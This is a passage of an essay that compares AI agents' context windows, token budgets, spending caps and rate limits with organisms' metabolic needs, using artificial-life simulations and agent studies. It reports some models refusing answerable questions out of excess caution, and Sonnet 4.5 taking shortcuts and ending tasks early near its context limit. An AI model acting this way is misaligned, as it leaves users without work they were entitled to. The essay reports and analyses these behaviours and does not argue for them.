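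Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo reject the language of norms altogether. Drawing on Wittgenstein, they argue that it is deeply paradoxical to attribute norms to an agent outside any social practice, and that dispositions often explain living processes better. On this view, a bacterium tends to swim towards sugar and tends to die if it doesn't, but it gets nothing right or wrong. I don't think the protocell model can refute them, since its equation would be the same under either description. But their objection doesn't affect the boundary at 1.76 or the amount of food needed to get back across it, and those are enough for a comparison with tokens.

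Viability limits also differ in where they come from. In *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026) call viability *extrinsic* when the modeller decides what counts as death and *intrinsic* when the limit follows from the processes that keep the system going. Most cell models are extrinsic. In one simulation of *E. coli* under antibiotics, a cell dies when a hole in its wall exceeds a set size. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul derive the glider's limit from its own operational closure. They sort the possible combinations of glider and surroundings by whether the glider survives the next step.

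Biologists can't readily identify an intrinsic limit for real cells either. McShaffrey and colleagues note that experimenters measure signs of death and disagree about when, during its collapse, a starved cell actually dies. But the limit can still be the cell's own even if its location is uncertain, because an experimenter can't save the cell by choosing a different threshold.

### Five questions to ask of any supply

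These definitions suggest five questions, which apply equally to sugar, battery charge, money and tokens:

1. Does the supply run down while the system is idle?
2. Does running out undo the system or only stop it?
3. Can the system's own activity renew the supply?
4. Does the system use the supply to make and repair its own parts?
5. Does the limit arise from the system's organisation or from someone's decision?

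The question about running down comes from the idle cell and is the easiest to answer, because it only requires watching the balance. The question about undoing comes from the removal test and from Nave's distinction between ceasing to operate and ceasing to exist. Even in biology, some cases are awkward. A dormant spore can use almost no energy for years and then revive, although a metabolism had to build it and it will eventually fail.

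A system can help sustain itself by renewing its supply or by using that supply to repair its parts. Walter's tortoise was supposed to recharge itself, but would have used none of that charge to replace a worn valve. A system that does both comes much nearer to Di Paolo's definition, provided that its parts would otherwise decay. Asking where the limit comes from distinguishes the protocell's 1.76 from a threshold that a programmer types in, but the question needs some care because people also choose the conditions in which real bacteria live. A technician can starve bacteria by withholding sugar, but doesn't decide how much sugar they need.

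A bacterium passes all five tests. A candle flame does surprisingly well, since it cannot idle without burning wax, it ceases to exist when the wax is gone, and the temperature it needs comes from the chemistry of burning. It also draws up its own fuel, though it can't find another candle, and it has hardly any lasting parts to repair. Passing all five tests would therefore show that a supply works much as food does, but not that whatever uses it has a point of view. To conclude that it does, enactivists would also require adaptivity, and critics such as Villalobos and Ward would require still more.

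## How context windows fill up and what is lost

The context window is awkward to compare with hunger because it fills up, whereas a store of food or money runs down. An agent starts a run with most of the window empty, and everything it reads or writes takes up space until there is no room for the next step.

### Why the window is finite

A language model uses an operation called attention to compare each token in its context with every earlier one and draw most on those that are relevant. This lets it connect the word "it" on the last page of a contract with a noun on the first. But the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the context's length. A context of 1,000 tokens contains about 500,000 pairs, while one of a million tokens contains about 500 billion, and every block of the model makes its own comparisons.

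The software keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens in the chips' memory so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. In GPT-3, these results are two lists of 12,288 numbers per token in each of the 96 blocks, or about 2.4 million numbers per token. GPT-3 could take only 2,048 tokens at once. With 200,000 tokens, it would have had to store about 470 billion numbers, more than twice as many as its 175 billion weights. Newer designs share or compress the results, which has helped developers lengthen the window, but each extra token still takes up memory. Models also tend to become unreliable on texts much longer than those they were trained on unless developers adapt them.

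According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, all four current models have windows of a million tokens, from Claude Fable 5.2 down to the small, cheap Haiku 5.5. Some older models have windows of 200,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output. Output counts towards the limit because the window holds both the text the model receives and the text it generates. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which is longer than *War and Peace*.

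### Filling 200,000 tokens

Suppose an agent has a window of 200,000 tokens, its instructions take up 10,000, and each step, perhaps a short command and the contents of a file, adds 3,000. (In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulation of a Claude Code session with a window of this size, the harness's basic instructions take up 4,200 tokens before the user has typed anything.) The instructions leave 190,000 tokens for the work. After 63 steps the context is 199,000 tokens long, and a 64th step doesn't fit.

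The model reads 10,000 tokens at the first step, 13,000 at the second and 196,000 at the 63rd. Without caching, the total it has to process is

10,000 + 13,000 + … + 196,000 = 6,489,000 tokens

or about 6.5 million. A window of a million tokens would let the same agent take 330 steps, but it would read about 166 million tokens along the way. A window five times as large therefore brings about 26 times as much reading, so an operator may have good reason to keep the context short even when there is plenty of room.

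The context window fills only while the agent is working. If the agent stops after step 40 and resumes a month later, its context is still 130,000 tokens long. The window therefore differs from a cell's store of energy on the first of the five questions, which is whether a supply runs down while the system is idle.

### Decline before the window is full

Models tend to use a context less well as it gets longer, even when it is far from full. The most detailed test from 2025 is Chroma's *Context Rot*, which covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma works on software that retrieves relevant material for models, so it has some commercial interest in showing that long contexts work badly. But the test's design is sound, and Chroma published the code.

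Most of Chroma's experiments extend the standard needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers hide a sentence in a long text and ask a model about it. Models get nearly perfect scores on the usual version, where the question and the hidden sentence share words. Chroma's researchers kept the question and the sentence fixed and varied only the amount of surrounding text, so that longer tests did not also have harder questions. They used eight text lengths and eleven positions for the sentence, and made about 194,000 calls to the models in all.

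One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and the researchers hid the answer among essays by the investor Paul Graham. The models did worse as the text grew, and they declined faster when the answer's wording was less like the question's. One misleading sentence, such as advice from a college *professor*, lowered accuracy further, and four lowered it more. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the surrounding sentences into a random order than when the essays were left intact, for reasons Chroma doesn't explain.

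Another experiment used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. The full history averaged about 113,000 tokens, while the parts needed to answer the question averaged only about 300. Every model did better when given only those parts. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer when the evidence seemed ambiguous. Asked how many days separated a gardening workshop from the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did. Some of the measured decline therefore came from excessive caution, though in this case the model was cautious because it failed to use the dates in its context.

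The models also made mistakes when copying text. Chroma's researchers gave them between 25 and 10,000 repetitions of a word such as "apple", with a single "apples" in the sequence, and asked for an exact copy. All of them became less accurate as the text got longer. Google's Gemini models typically began adding words that weren't in the original once it reached around 500 to 750 words, a tiny fraction of their windows.

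Later models handle long contexts better. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6, from early 2026, improved substantially at retrieving information from them. But Anthropic's *Context windows* guide, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5, still warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows. A context window may therefore hold a good deal more text than the model can use reliably.

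### What happens at the limit

The crudest way to deal with a full window is to drop text. Some chat programs delete the oldest messages as new ones arrive. An agent run this way would lose its instructions first, unless the harness protected them, and could carry on with no sign that they were missing. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's interface used to cut off the excess silently, and from Claude Sonnet 3.7 onwards it returned an error instead. With the 4.5 generation and later models, it accepts the request, lets the model write until the window is full, then cuts the answer off and returns a code that gives the reason.

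Compaction avoids this by replacing most of the context with a summary. The harness has to start before the window is full, to leave room for the summary. In the worked example, it might compact the context after 60 steps, at 190,000 tokens. If a 5,000-token summary replaces the 180,000 tokens of accumulated work, the context shrinks to 15,000 tokens. The agent can then take nearly 60 more steps before the next compaction, and the cycle can repeat for as long as someone pays for the tokens.

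The drawback is that someone or something has to choose which 5,000 tokens' worth of information to keep. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes such choices as irreversible and notes that it is hard to know which tokens later steps will need. For example, a summary might record how the agent fixed a bug but leave out the two fixes that failed first, and the agent might then try them again. A harness can be more selective by deleting only old tool results, such as the contents of a file that the agent could reopen. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) compares these methods with giving the agent a memory it can write to.

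Notes in files survive whatever happens to the context, but their value depends on what the agent writes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* includes notes that Claude models made during a long game of Pokémon. An earlier model recorded that Weedle is a caterpillar Pokémon and that poisoned Pokémon should go to a Pokémon Center. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and organized ten files into directories, including a file of lessons from its own failures. One entry gave the position of a wall it had confirmed was solid along its whole length, so the model might not have to test the wall again in a later context.

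The harness can also clear the window and start a fresh run that reads a handover from the old one. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests telling the new run to read a progress file, a list of tests and the history of code changes. It says this sometimes works better than compaction because recent models are very good at working out the state of a project from its files. Neither method makes up for poor planning. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* reports that Opus 4.5, working across successive context windows with automatic compaction, did not manage to build a production-quality web application from a brief high-level request.

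Material that leaves the window can still exist elsewhere. Anthropic's Managed Agents service keeps a complete log of each session outside the context, so the operator still has old results that the agent may no longer see. The harness can fetch earlier events from this log, and if it crashes, a new harness can read the log and resume from the last event.

### Models that track the remaining space

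Anthropic has trained Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 to use a running count of the space left in the context window, a feature it calls context awareness. When a conversation starts, the software adds a line stating the size of the window. After each tool call, it adds another stating how many tokens have been used and how many remain, such as 35,000 used out of a million and 965,000 remaining. Anthropic also calls the remaining space a "token budget", which is confusing because the agent in the worked example could use up a paid budget of 6 million tokens without ever filling its window.

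Models were meant to keep working to the end of their context window, but Sonnet 4.5 often did not. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tested the model around its release in September 2025. According to Kellogg's summary of the company's account in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025), Cognition had to rewrite Devin because the model summarized aggressively near the end of its window and wrote its thoughts and observations to files. It also took shortcuts and finished tasks too early. According to fischerafael, in *The model that learned to worry*, it consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were oddly precise. As part of its remedy, Cognition switched on the version of the model with a million-token window.

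Engineers at Anthropic saw the same behaviour, which they call "context anxiety", while building a harness for agents that write whole applications. Compaction wasn't enough to stop Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early, so they cleared the window and started fresh agents with written handovers. This worked, but made the harness slower and more complicated and used more tokens. The next model they tried, Opus 4.5, hardly behaved this way, so they removed the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction.

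Newer models still do this occasionally. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that in very long sessions the model may, in rare cases, suggest starting a new session, offer to hand over its work, or cut back what it had planned to do. This happens most often when the harness shows a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the count where possible, or otherwise to tell the model that it has plenty of context left. Its general prompting guide, which also covers Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, warns that Claude may try to wrap up near the limit if it isn't told that the harness will compact the context.

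Anthropic's remedies make it hard to take the word "anxiety" literally. A sentence of reassurance can change how much a model hurries without freeing any tokens, and a countdown can make it hurry when there is plenty of room. The hurry seems to depend mainly on what the text implies about the limit. A calorie-free sweetener may also fool an animal for a while, but the shortage of energy continues to affect its body.

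### Hunger, waste, fatigue and lifespan

As an agent works, the free space in its context window shrinks, so a gauge of that space would look like a fuel gauge. But unlike a hungry animal, which needs food, an agent with a full context needs to remove some of its contents, and giving it more to read makes the problem worse.

An agent's context fills with the products of its own activity, much as a vat of grape juice accumulates the alcohol that yeast makes from sugar. The alcohol eventually stops the yeast growing, sometimes with sugar left over, and an agent can likewise run out of room while it still has plenty of money to spend. Old tool results are waste in nearly the same sense as the alcohol. They are no longer useful, and Chroma's experiments with misleading sentences suggest that they can do harm, especially when they resemble what the agent is looking for. But yeast has little use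 for its alcohol, while an agent's transcript also contains its instructions, its plan and everything it has found out, so discarding all of it would leave the agent without a task.

Fatigue fits the gradual decline better, since performance falls well before anything stops and a fresh start restores it, much as sleep does. When Chroma gave the small model Qwen3-8B 5,000 words to copy, nearly all of them "golden", its output instead read like a complaint that it needed to chill out and might go to the beach. But exertion doesn't explain the question-answering results, because the models received the long text all at once, with no earlier work, and still did worse than with a short one. The weights don't tire either, and can handle another user's short request while a long one is going badly.

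A long context is more like the weak battery in Grey Walter's robot tortoises than a low token balance is, because the decline in recall affects what the model writes even when no token count is displayed. But Walter designed the tortoises so that a weak battery sent them towards their charger. Poorer recall doesn't prompt an agent to compact its context, and it probably makes the agent worse at choosing what to keep.

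A context limit can also be compared to a fixed lifespan. Human cells in a dish typically divide about 50 times and then stop, however well a technician feeds them, largely because the protective ends of their chromosomes get shorter with each division. An agent with room for 63 steps has a similar limit, since only activity uses up the steps and extra money doesn't add more. Context anxiety fits this comparison better than it fits hunger, because a hungry animal usually looks for food, while Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish its work and wrote things down. Some animals put more of their resources into reproduction when they are near death, which biologists call terminal investment, and leaving notes for the next run might be seen as similar. The lifespan comparison holds only if nobody intervenes, since a 5,000-token summary is enough to renew the agent's allowance of steps.

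Probably nothing dies when a context ends, either. The weights and the deployment survive, as they do when a budget runs out. After compaction, the run continues too. After a reset, a new run takes over the task. The user may notice little difference, but anyone who identifies the agent with the conversation's memory thread, as Chalmers does, has to decide how much of the thread a summary preserves. In either case, the agent loses any detail that isn't carried over, which is more like forgetting than starving. Unlike a starved cell, which nobody can revive from a record of its chemistry, the agent can resume from the same point if the harness has saved the old transcript and an operator feeds it back to the same weights.

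### Repair or housekeeping

Compaction is much more like maintenance by the harness than like an organism repairing itself, because the harness usually does most of it. The harness monitors the length of the context, triggers compaction, prompts the model to write a summary, and replaces the old messages with it. A harness that only clears old tool results may not need the model at all.

Compaction is arguably a form of repair, because the agent's later steps depend on the summary. If the summary leaves out something important, the run may go wrong, so by writing a good one the model helps sustain its own later activity. Sonnet 4.5 did more of this for itself by writing notes without being asked, and agents that rewrite their own identity files go further. An agent that decided when to compact and chose well what to keep would be doing something like what Di Paolo calls adaptivity.

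Di Paolo and Thompson's removal test still counts against treating compaction as metabolism, because a different model or a person could write the summary instead. Metabolic repair also counteracts decay, whereas a context left at 199,000 tokens doesn't change. Compaction makes room for more work, so an agent that has finished its work doesn't need it.

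## Token budgets, spending caps and rate limits

Compaction lets an agent keep working, but somebody has to pay for the tokens it then uses. There are several ways to limit that spending, and the model may not be able to see the limit.

### How four limits work

The simplest limit is a maximum output length, which the developer sets in each request. Anthropic's interface calls it max_tokens, and one of OpenAI's calls it max_output_tokens. The provider's server stops the model when it has written that many tokens, even in mid-sentence. According to the technology site All Things How, Anthropic's models are not given the number, so they can't adjust their output to fit it. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that the server returns the unfinished text with a code giving the reason it stopped. The harness can then send the text back for the model to continue. If the output stops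 in the middle of a tool call, the harness has to repeat the request with a higher limit, because it can't run an incomplete command.

A task budget is a token limit that the model can see but the server doesn't enforce. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens, and the server keeps inserting a marker into the text that shows how many remain. The budget covers everything the model does in response to one user message, and it counts each piece of text once, however often the model rereads it. In Anthropic's example, an agent with 100,000 tokens checks some code for security problems. It first writes 5,000 tokens, including a command, which leaves about 95,000. The command's 2,800-token output and the model's 4,000-token next step bring that down to 88,200. After another 1,200 tokens of output and a 6,000-token report, the agent finishes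 with 81,000 left.

The countdown is meant to help the model pace itself and finish with a summary. The model may still overshoot its budget if stopping would be more disruptive than completing what it is doing. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a limit and a budget, which an agent has to reason about. A user can renew a task budget by typing "Continue", although for now the countdown still subtracts any earlier text left in the context. When the developer's own software compacts the context, it has to send the server the number of tokens the agent has already used, or the countdown resets to the full total.

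A monthly spending cap applies to a whole account. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for three tiers of customer, who can also set lower ones. Once an account reaches its tier's cap, the server returns an error for every request until midnight UTC on the first of the next month, unless the customer obtains a higher limit. The model gets no warning, because the requests no longer reach it. All the agents in an organisation share the same cap, so heavy spending by some can stop an agent that has spent almost nothing.

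A rate limit restricts how fast a customer can use a service. Anthropic sets separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, partly to share its capacity fairly among customers. It enforces them with a method called a token bucket, whose "tokens" are permissions, not units of text. Suppose a bucket holds at most ten permissions and gains one a second. An agent that sends ten requests at once empties it, and the server refuses an eleventh. After ten seconds without requests, the bucket is full again. A refusal usually includes the number of seconds to wait. The harness waits and sends the same request again, so the model receives the same input as it would have without the delay.

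### How agents spend

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary coding runs, with no budget as part of the experiment. They took 500 real problems from software projects on GitHub, each with tests that check whether a repair works. Eight models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, attempted every problem four times in the same harness, for a total of 16,000 runs.

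The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. On average, they used about 7 million more tokens on the problem that took the most than on the one that took the fewest. When the same model worked on the same problem several times, its highest token count was typically twice its lowest, and in extreme cases thirty times.

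When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. They also kept using tokens when they were making no progress. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved, while for GPT-5 the difference was under half a million.

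Many foraging animals leave a patch of food when it stops yielding much, and staying would burn energy they need to survive. An agent with an ample budget loses nothing of its own by continuing an unproductive task, but its operator does, and may do better to end the run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that on open-ended tasks agents improve quickly at first, but continuing eventually gives worse results than spending the same tokens on independent fresh attempts. Fresh attempts are attractive only because producing a replacement agent takes no resources.

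Bai and colleagues also tested whether models could predict their own token use. Each agent inspected the code and estimated the tokens it would need, without attempting the repair. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear match, and every model tended to underestimate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the estimates as on the tasks, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6 per cent as many on the estimates as on the tasks. Jiaxin Pei, a co-author, told Smith that models' inability to predict their token use is the main obstacle to charging for agents by result.

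Agents have trouble predicting their token use partly because they can't know how much text their tools will return. Human experts didn't predict it well either. Of the problems they expected to take a programmer under 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that specifying the request carefully could substantially reduce spending on some tasks. Unlike the energy a cell needs for upkeep, the number of tokens an agent "needs" therefore depends heavily on the task and on how someone describes it.

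### Whether it helps to show agents what they have left

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a limited number of web searches and page visits to answer difficult questions. Allowed 100 of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used an average of 14 searches and 1.4 page visits, and answered 12.6 per cent of the questions in one test correctly. The researchers then added a tracker that gave the model initial advice on using its allowance and showed what remained after each tool call. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three tests.

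With an allowance of only ten, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's spending from 5.2 to 6.8 cents per question and its accuracy from 10.3 to 12.8 per cent. Without the tracker, the model reached about the same accuracy only with the larger allowance, at 9.9 cents per question.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the information itself caused such gains. In the study, an open model with 30 billion weights tried to repair small Python programs, with 544 runs per condition. Without a binding cap, it succeeded in 73.5 per cent of runs. A cap that allowed about two attempts, and that the model was not told about, reduced this to 53.5 per cent. The cap also reduced the tokens used per successful repair from 13,720 to 1,179, so it would suit an operator who could accept more failures.

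Adding a sentence that stated the budget raised the success rate under the cap to 57.9 per cent, but a placebo sentence raised it to 60.7 per cent. The placebo was of similar length and described the task as one of a batch of automated evaluations. A countdown at every turn also did no better than an equally frequent irrelevant message. It is unclear why an irrelevant sentence should help. Any addition to the prompt may change what a model writes, or the mention of an evaluation may have mattered. Nabi and colleagues tested only one placebo wording.

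Liu and colleagues had no placebo, and their gains were smaller than the 7.2 points that the irrelevant sentence produced for Nabi and colleagues. But an agent with money for only two attempts has very little to allocate compared with one that has dozens of searches, and searches are easier to count than tokens. The placebo result is therefore convincing for small repairs by a modest model, but it may not hold for a frontier model on a long task. A countdown can change what such a model does, as Anthropic found with context anxiety, although in that case it made the model finish too early.

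To use a balance well, an agent also has to judge how much work is left. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repairs and simulated warehouse management. They recorded runs without a budget, then replayed each one step by step to the model that had produced it. At each step, they told the model how much the run had used so far and asked it either to estimate a range for what it still needed or to declare the task impossible.

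In all four settings, all five models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. On runs that would fail, they still rated success as possible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. They typically predicted failure only in the last fifth of the run. Di Paolo's adaptive organism has to detect that it is approaching a limit while it can still avoid it, and by that standard the models' predictions of failure came too late.

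Late warnings were still useful to the operator. Lin and colleagues calculate that stopping a run whenever the model labelled it impossible would save between 28 and 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether a task was still feasible from 25.5 to about 90 per cent, though even after further training its estimated ranges contained the amount actually needed at most 47 per cent of the time. Developers seem able to improve a model's budget judgements, at least in part, without changing what happens to the agent when the budget runs out.

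### The metabolic coalgebra

In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) proposes a formal model of an agent with a limited supply, called a *metabolic coalgebra*. As Banu uses the term, a coalgebra describes a system by its possible states, specifying what the system outputs in each state and which state each possible input leads to next. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked, and a coin or a push moves it from one state to the other.

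In a metabolic coalgebra the state has two parts. One is a logical state, *l*, which for an agent might be its text and its plan. The other is a store of resources, *r*, such as tokens. A step that costs *c* has one of two results:

(*l*, *r*) → (*l*′, *r* − *c*) if *r* ≥ *c*

(*l*, *r*) → ⊥ if *r* < *c*

The symbol ⊥ stands for a terminal state in which execution has stalled. An agent with 1,000 tokens can take a step that uses 800, but a second would lead to ⊥. Nabi and colleagues' harness worked similarly. Before each call, it added the tokens already used, the expected length of the next context and 512 tokens for the answer, and ended the run if the sum exceeded the cap.

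Banu proves that such a budget guarantees an end, under certain conditions. Suppose the store starts at *R*, nothing refills it, and every step that changes anything costs at least *c*ₘᵢₙ, which is more than zero. After *N* such steps the store contains at most *R* − *Nc*ₘᵢₙ. Since it can't fall below zero, *N* can't exceed *R*/*c*ₘᵢₙ. An agent with 100,000 tokens whose steps each cost at least 500 can therefore take no more than 200 steps, whatever the model writes. (The proof also has to rule out an endless series of free steps in which nothing changes.)

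This guarantee is valuable to an operator because a model can otherwise repeat a failing action indefinitely. *Bounded Loops* (2026) provides a similar guarantee by limiting the number of attempts. It distinguishes loops that stop because the work passed a check from loops that stop because they ran out of attempts. The second outcome is a fact about the work, since it means the agent did not succeed within the limit.

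The guarantee disappears if the store can refill. If an operator adds 500 tokens after every 500-token step, the agent can run forever. Many real caps refill, so they don't guarantee that a deployment ends. An agent that spends $10 a day would never reach a $500 monthly cap.

Banu pairs the token budget with ATP, the molecule that cells use to power their reactions. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats tokens as a currency, the word Boden uses for ATP. But a body keeps recharging its ATP with energy from food, while an agent uses up its allowance once and then needs somebody to grant more. Banu's proof relies on a budget without refills, which ensures that activity will stop. No organism could live under that condition for long. Metabolism can't ensure that an organism will survive, but it keeps postponing a breakdown that would otherwise happen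 soon.

Banu's model also leaves out upkeep, so an idle system uses up nothing. A programmer could add upkeep by subtracting *u* at every clock tick. A system without income would then last at most *R*/*u* ticks, busy or idle. Some simulations do make running out fatal in this way.

Di Paolo and Thompson's reservation about decay functions would still apply, because the shortage does not change the rule the system follows at each step. If somebody restored the store and the logical state, the system could continue as before.

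Banu's biological names for the stalled state obscure this point. One is ischaemia, a loss of blood supply, from which tissue can recover if the blood returns soon enough. The other is apoptosis, or programmed cell death, an orderly process that needs ATP. A capped agent can recover after any length of time, and it doesn't have to do anything to stop. Banu states that the comparison concerns how systems connect inputs to outputs, not the mechanisms inside them, so the mismatch doesn't affect the proof. But it does allow a system to satisfy the definition of a metabolic coalgebra without metabolizing in Boden's strongest sense.

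### Pausing, spores and dried tardigrades

An agent's allowance under a rate limit grows while the agent is idle, whereas an idle cell's energy store shrinks. Being throttled is more like being tired, since rest is enough to fix it.

The agent loses very little by waiting. During a long delay, sometimes after only five minutes, the provider discards the stored results of earlier reading. Rereading a context of 130,000 tokens would then cost 65 cents at Opus 5's prices instead of 6.5 cents. A run with a time limit may also use up part of its time, and a website the agent was reading may change. But waiting doesn't change the model's weights or the text in its context. Every run already contains such gaps, because the model does no work for it while a tool is running, so waiting a minute for permission to send a request is no harder on the agent than waiting a minute for a slow program to finish.

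Longer pauses are riskier if nobody has prepared for them. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* warns that ending an agent may discard its learned strategies and unfinished plans, and calls for ways to save them. But if its session is saved, an agent that stops at a monthly cap on the 3rd can continue from the same point on the 1st of the next month.

This suggests an argument that tokens are not to an agent what food is to an organism. An organism must keep metabolizing to exist, but an agent doesn't have to keep computing, so its existence doesn't depend on a supply of tokens. The argument is a version of Jonas's point about machines at rest.

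Dormant organisms are the obvious objection to the argument's first premise. Bacterial spores can survive for decades with almost no detectable metabolism. Some species of tardigrade, animals mostly less than a millimetre long, can do something similar. As its surroundings dry out, the tardigrade pulls in its legs, loses nearly all its water and shrivels into a barrel shape called a tun. Its metabolism becomes too slow to measure. Years later, it can be walking again within hours of getting wet. If a tardigrade can stop metabolizing without ceasing to exist, the premise is false as it stands.

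One reply is that an organism has to prepare before it can pause. A bacterium spends hours building a spore, using energy and materials it obtained while active. Tardigrades need time to produce protective molecules and rearrange their bodies, and most die if they dry too fast. A throttled agent needs no preparation, because the server can refuse its request at any moment and the harness will still have the text when the wait is over.

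Frozen human embryos are a problem for this reply. Technicians replace much of the water in an embryo with protective chemicals and cool it in liquid nitrogen, and healthy children have been born from embryos stored for about 30 years. The embryo doesn't cause its own pause, so the fact that an outsider can stop and restart a system doesn't show that the system never had a metabolism.

Another reply is that dormancy slows decay but doesn't stop it. Oxygen and radiation gradually damage a dried tardigrade's DNA, which it can't repair until it revives, and the longer it stays dry, the less likely it is to revive. Disks decay too, but a saved session's text can be copied exactly onto a new disk any number of times, whereas nobody can restore a spoiled tardigrade from a copy. This difference is real, but it has more to do with how easily each can be preserved than with whether it needs a supply.

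Defenders of the argument could also accept that a dormant organism is temporarily not living in the full sense. This is easier for Boden than for Maturana and Varela, who don't allow autopoiesis to pause and would have to deny that the tun is the same living system in a paused state. But anyone who lets organisms pause in this way has to let an agent pause too, and can't count its pauses as evidence against it.

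The argument is better if it compares organisms and agents while both are active. A walking tardigrade or a thawed embryo, with no drying or freezing to protect it, soon suffers damage without oxygen that restoring the oxygen won't undo. An agent that loses its supply of tokens halfway through a task, without warning or protection, needs only more tokens to continue.

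## Simulations in which running out ends a program

For more than thirty years, researchers have built simulated worlds in which a program that uses its resources badly can disappear. The earliest programs were a few dozen instructions long and kept no record of what they had used. Recent simulations contain language models that can read their own balance and write about what will happen when it reaches zero. Both kinds of program can come to use resources sparingly, as animals do, and some of the language models act as if frightened. Whether this behaviour is related to metabolic need depends on what causes it.

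### Programs that competed for processor time

Around 1990, the biologist Tom Ray built a virtual world called Tierra. Ray held that virtual creatures can be alive, a view Boden rejected. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, he likens processor time to energy and memory to matter. A run starts with one program of 80 instructions in a block of memory that holds about 60,000. The program finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of the same length, copies itself into it one instruction at a time, and starts again. The first copy takes 839 steps of processor time. A scheduler called the slicer gives every program a short turn on the processor. Once the programs fill about 80 per cent of the memory, a routine called the reaper begins to remove them, roughly oldest first, although programs that make errors are removed sooner.

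Tierra occasionally miscopies an instruction, so some copies are shorter or quicker than the original. Within a few hours, evolution produced a program of 22 instructions that copies itself in 146 steps. If it and the ancestor get turns of equal length, it makes 5.75 copies in the time the ancestor takes to make one. Other programs got by with fewer instructions by using another program's code. One parasite of 45 instructions had lost its copying routine and ran a neighbour's instead.

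None of these programs registers a need. The 22-instruction program does not measure processor time, the state of the memory or its place in the reaper's queue, and it would copy itself in the same way if it were the only program on the machine. It became common because its ancestors left more copies than their competitors did.

Whether evolution favoured short or long programs depended on how Ray set the length of each program's turn. Equal turns favour short programs. Ray could also make each turn proportional to the program's length, which would cut the 22-instruction program's advantage over the ancestor from 5.75 to about 1.6. In long runs with proportional turns, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions abruptly replaced populations of programs around 80 instructions long. When Ray favoured length outright, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions.

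A program in Tierra can't starve, because it has no store of processor time to use up. The slicer keeps giving it turns until the reaper removes it to make room in crowded memory. A removed program loses its turns and its protection from being overwritten, but its instructions stay intact until something overwrites them. Tierra also flips random bits throughout the memory, which is closer to bodily decay and prevents any program from lasting forever. The ancestor can't repair this damage, and its line continues only because it makes copies faster than the errors ruin them.

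Researchers at the California Institute of Technology created a successor, Avida, in 1993. In *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, Adami describes processor time as the resource "without which no program can survive". Each program gets a basic amount proportional to its length, and a bonus if it reads numbers from its surroundings, performs certain logical operations on them and writes out the result. The 2014 paper *Is information a selectable trait?* describes these computations as the digital analogue of an organism's metabolism.

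In Avida, gaining more processing time mattered more than using less of it. Experiments that began with a program of 20 instructions, able only to copy itself, readily produced programs several hundred instructions long that performed a good share of the 78 rewarded operations. A program that earns no bonus isn't removed for that reason, but it copies itself more slowly, and since the world is a grid of fixed size, its line tends to be displaced by faster ones. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) describes the removal of individual programs from the grid as random.

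Adami argues that such programs are real and only their world is simulated. If a programmer made neighbouring memory locations push and pull on one another like springs, a real disturbance would travel through the memory, whereas using a computer to solve the equations for a wave creates no wave in the machine. Like that disturbance, a self-copying program is a real pattern of electric charge, which Adami compares to bacteria living in an artificial dish.

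This is a good answer to the objection that the programs are immaterial, but not to Boden's objection that virtual creatures build no bodies. The charges in a computer's main memory leak away within a fraction of a second, so the machine's circuits keep renewing them, whatever pattern they hold. A program in Avida therefore has a physical form that needs constant upkeep, but the program does none of it.

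### A market that selected prompts

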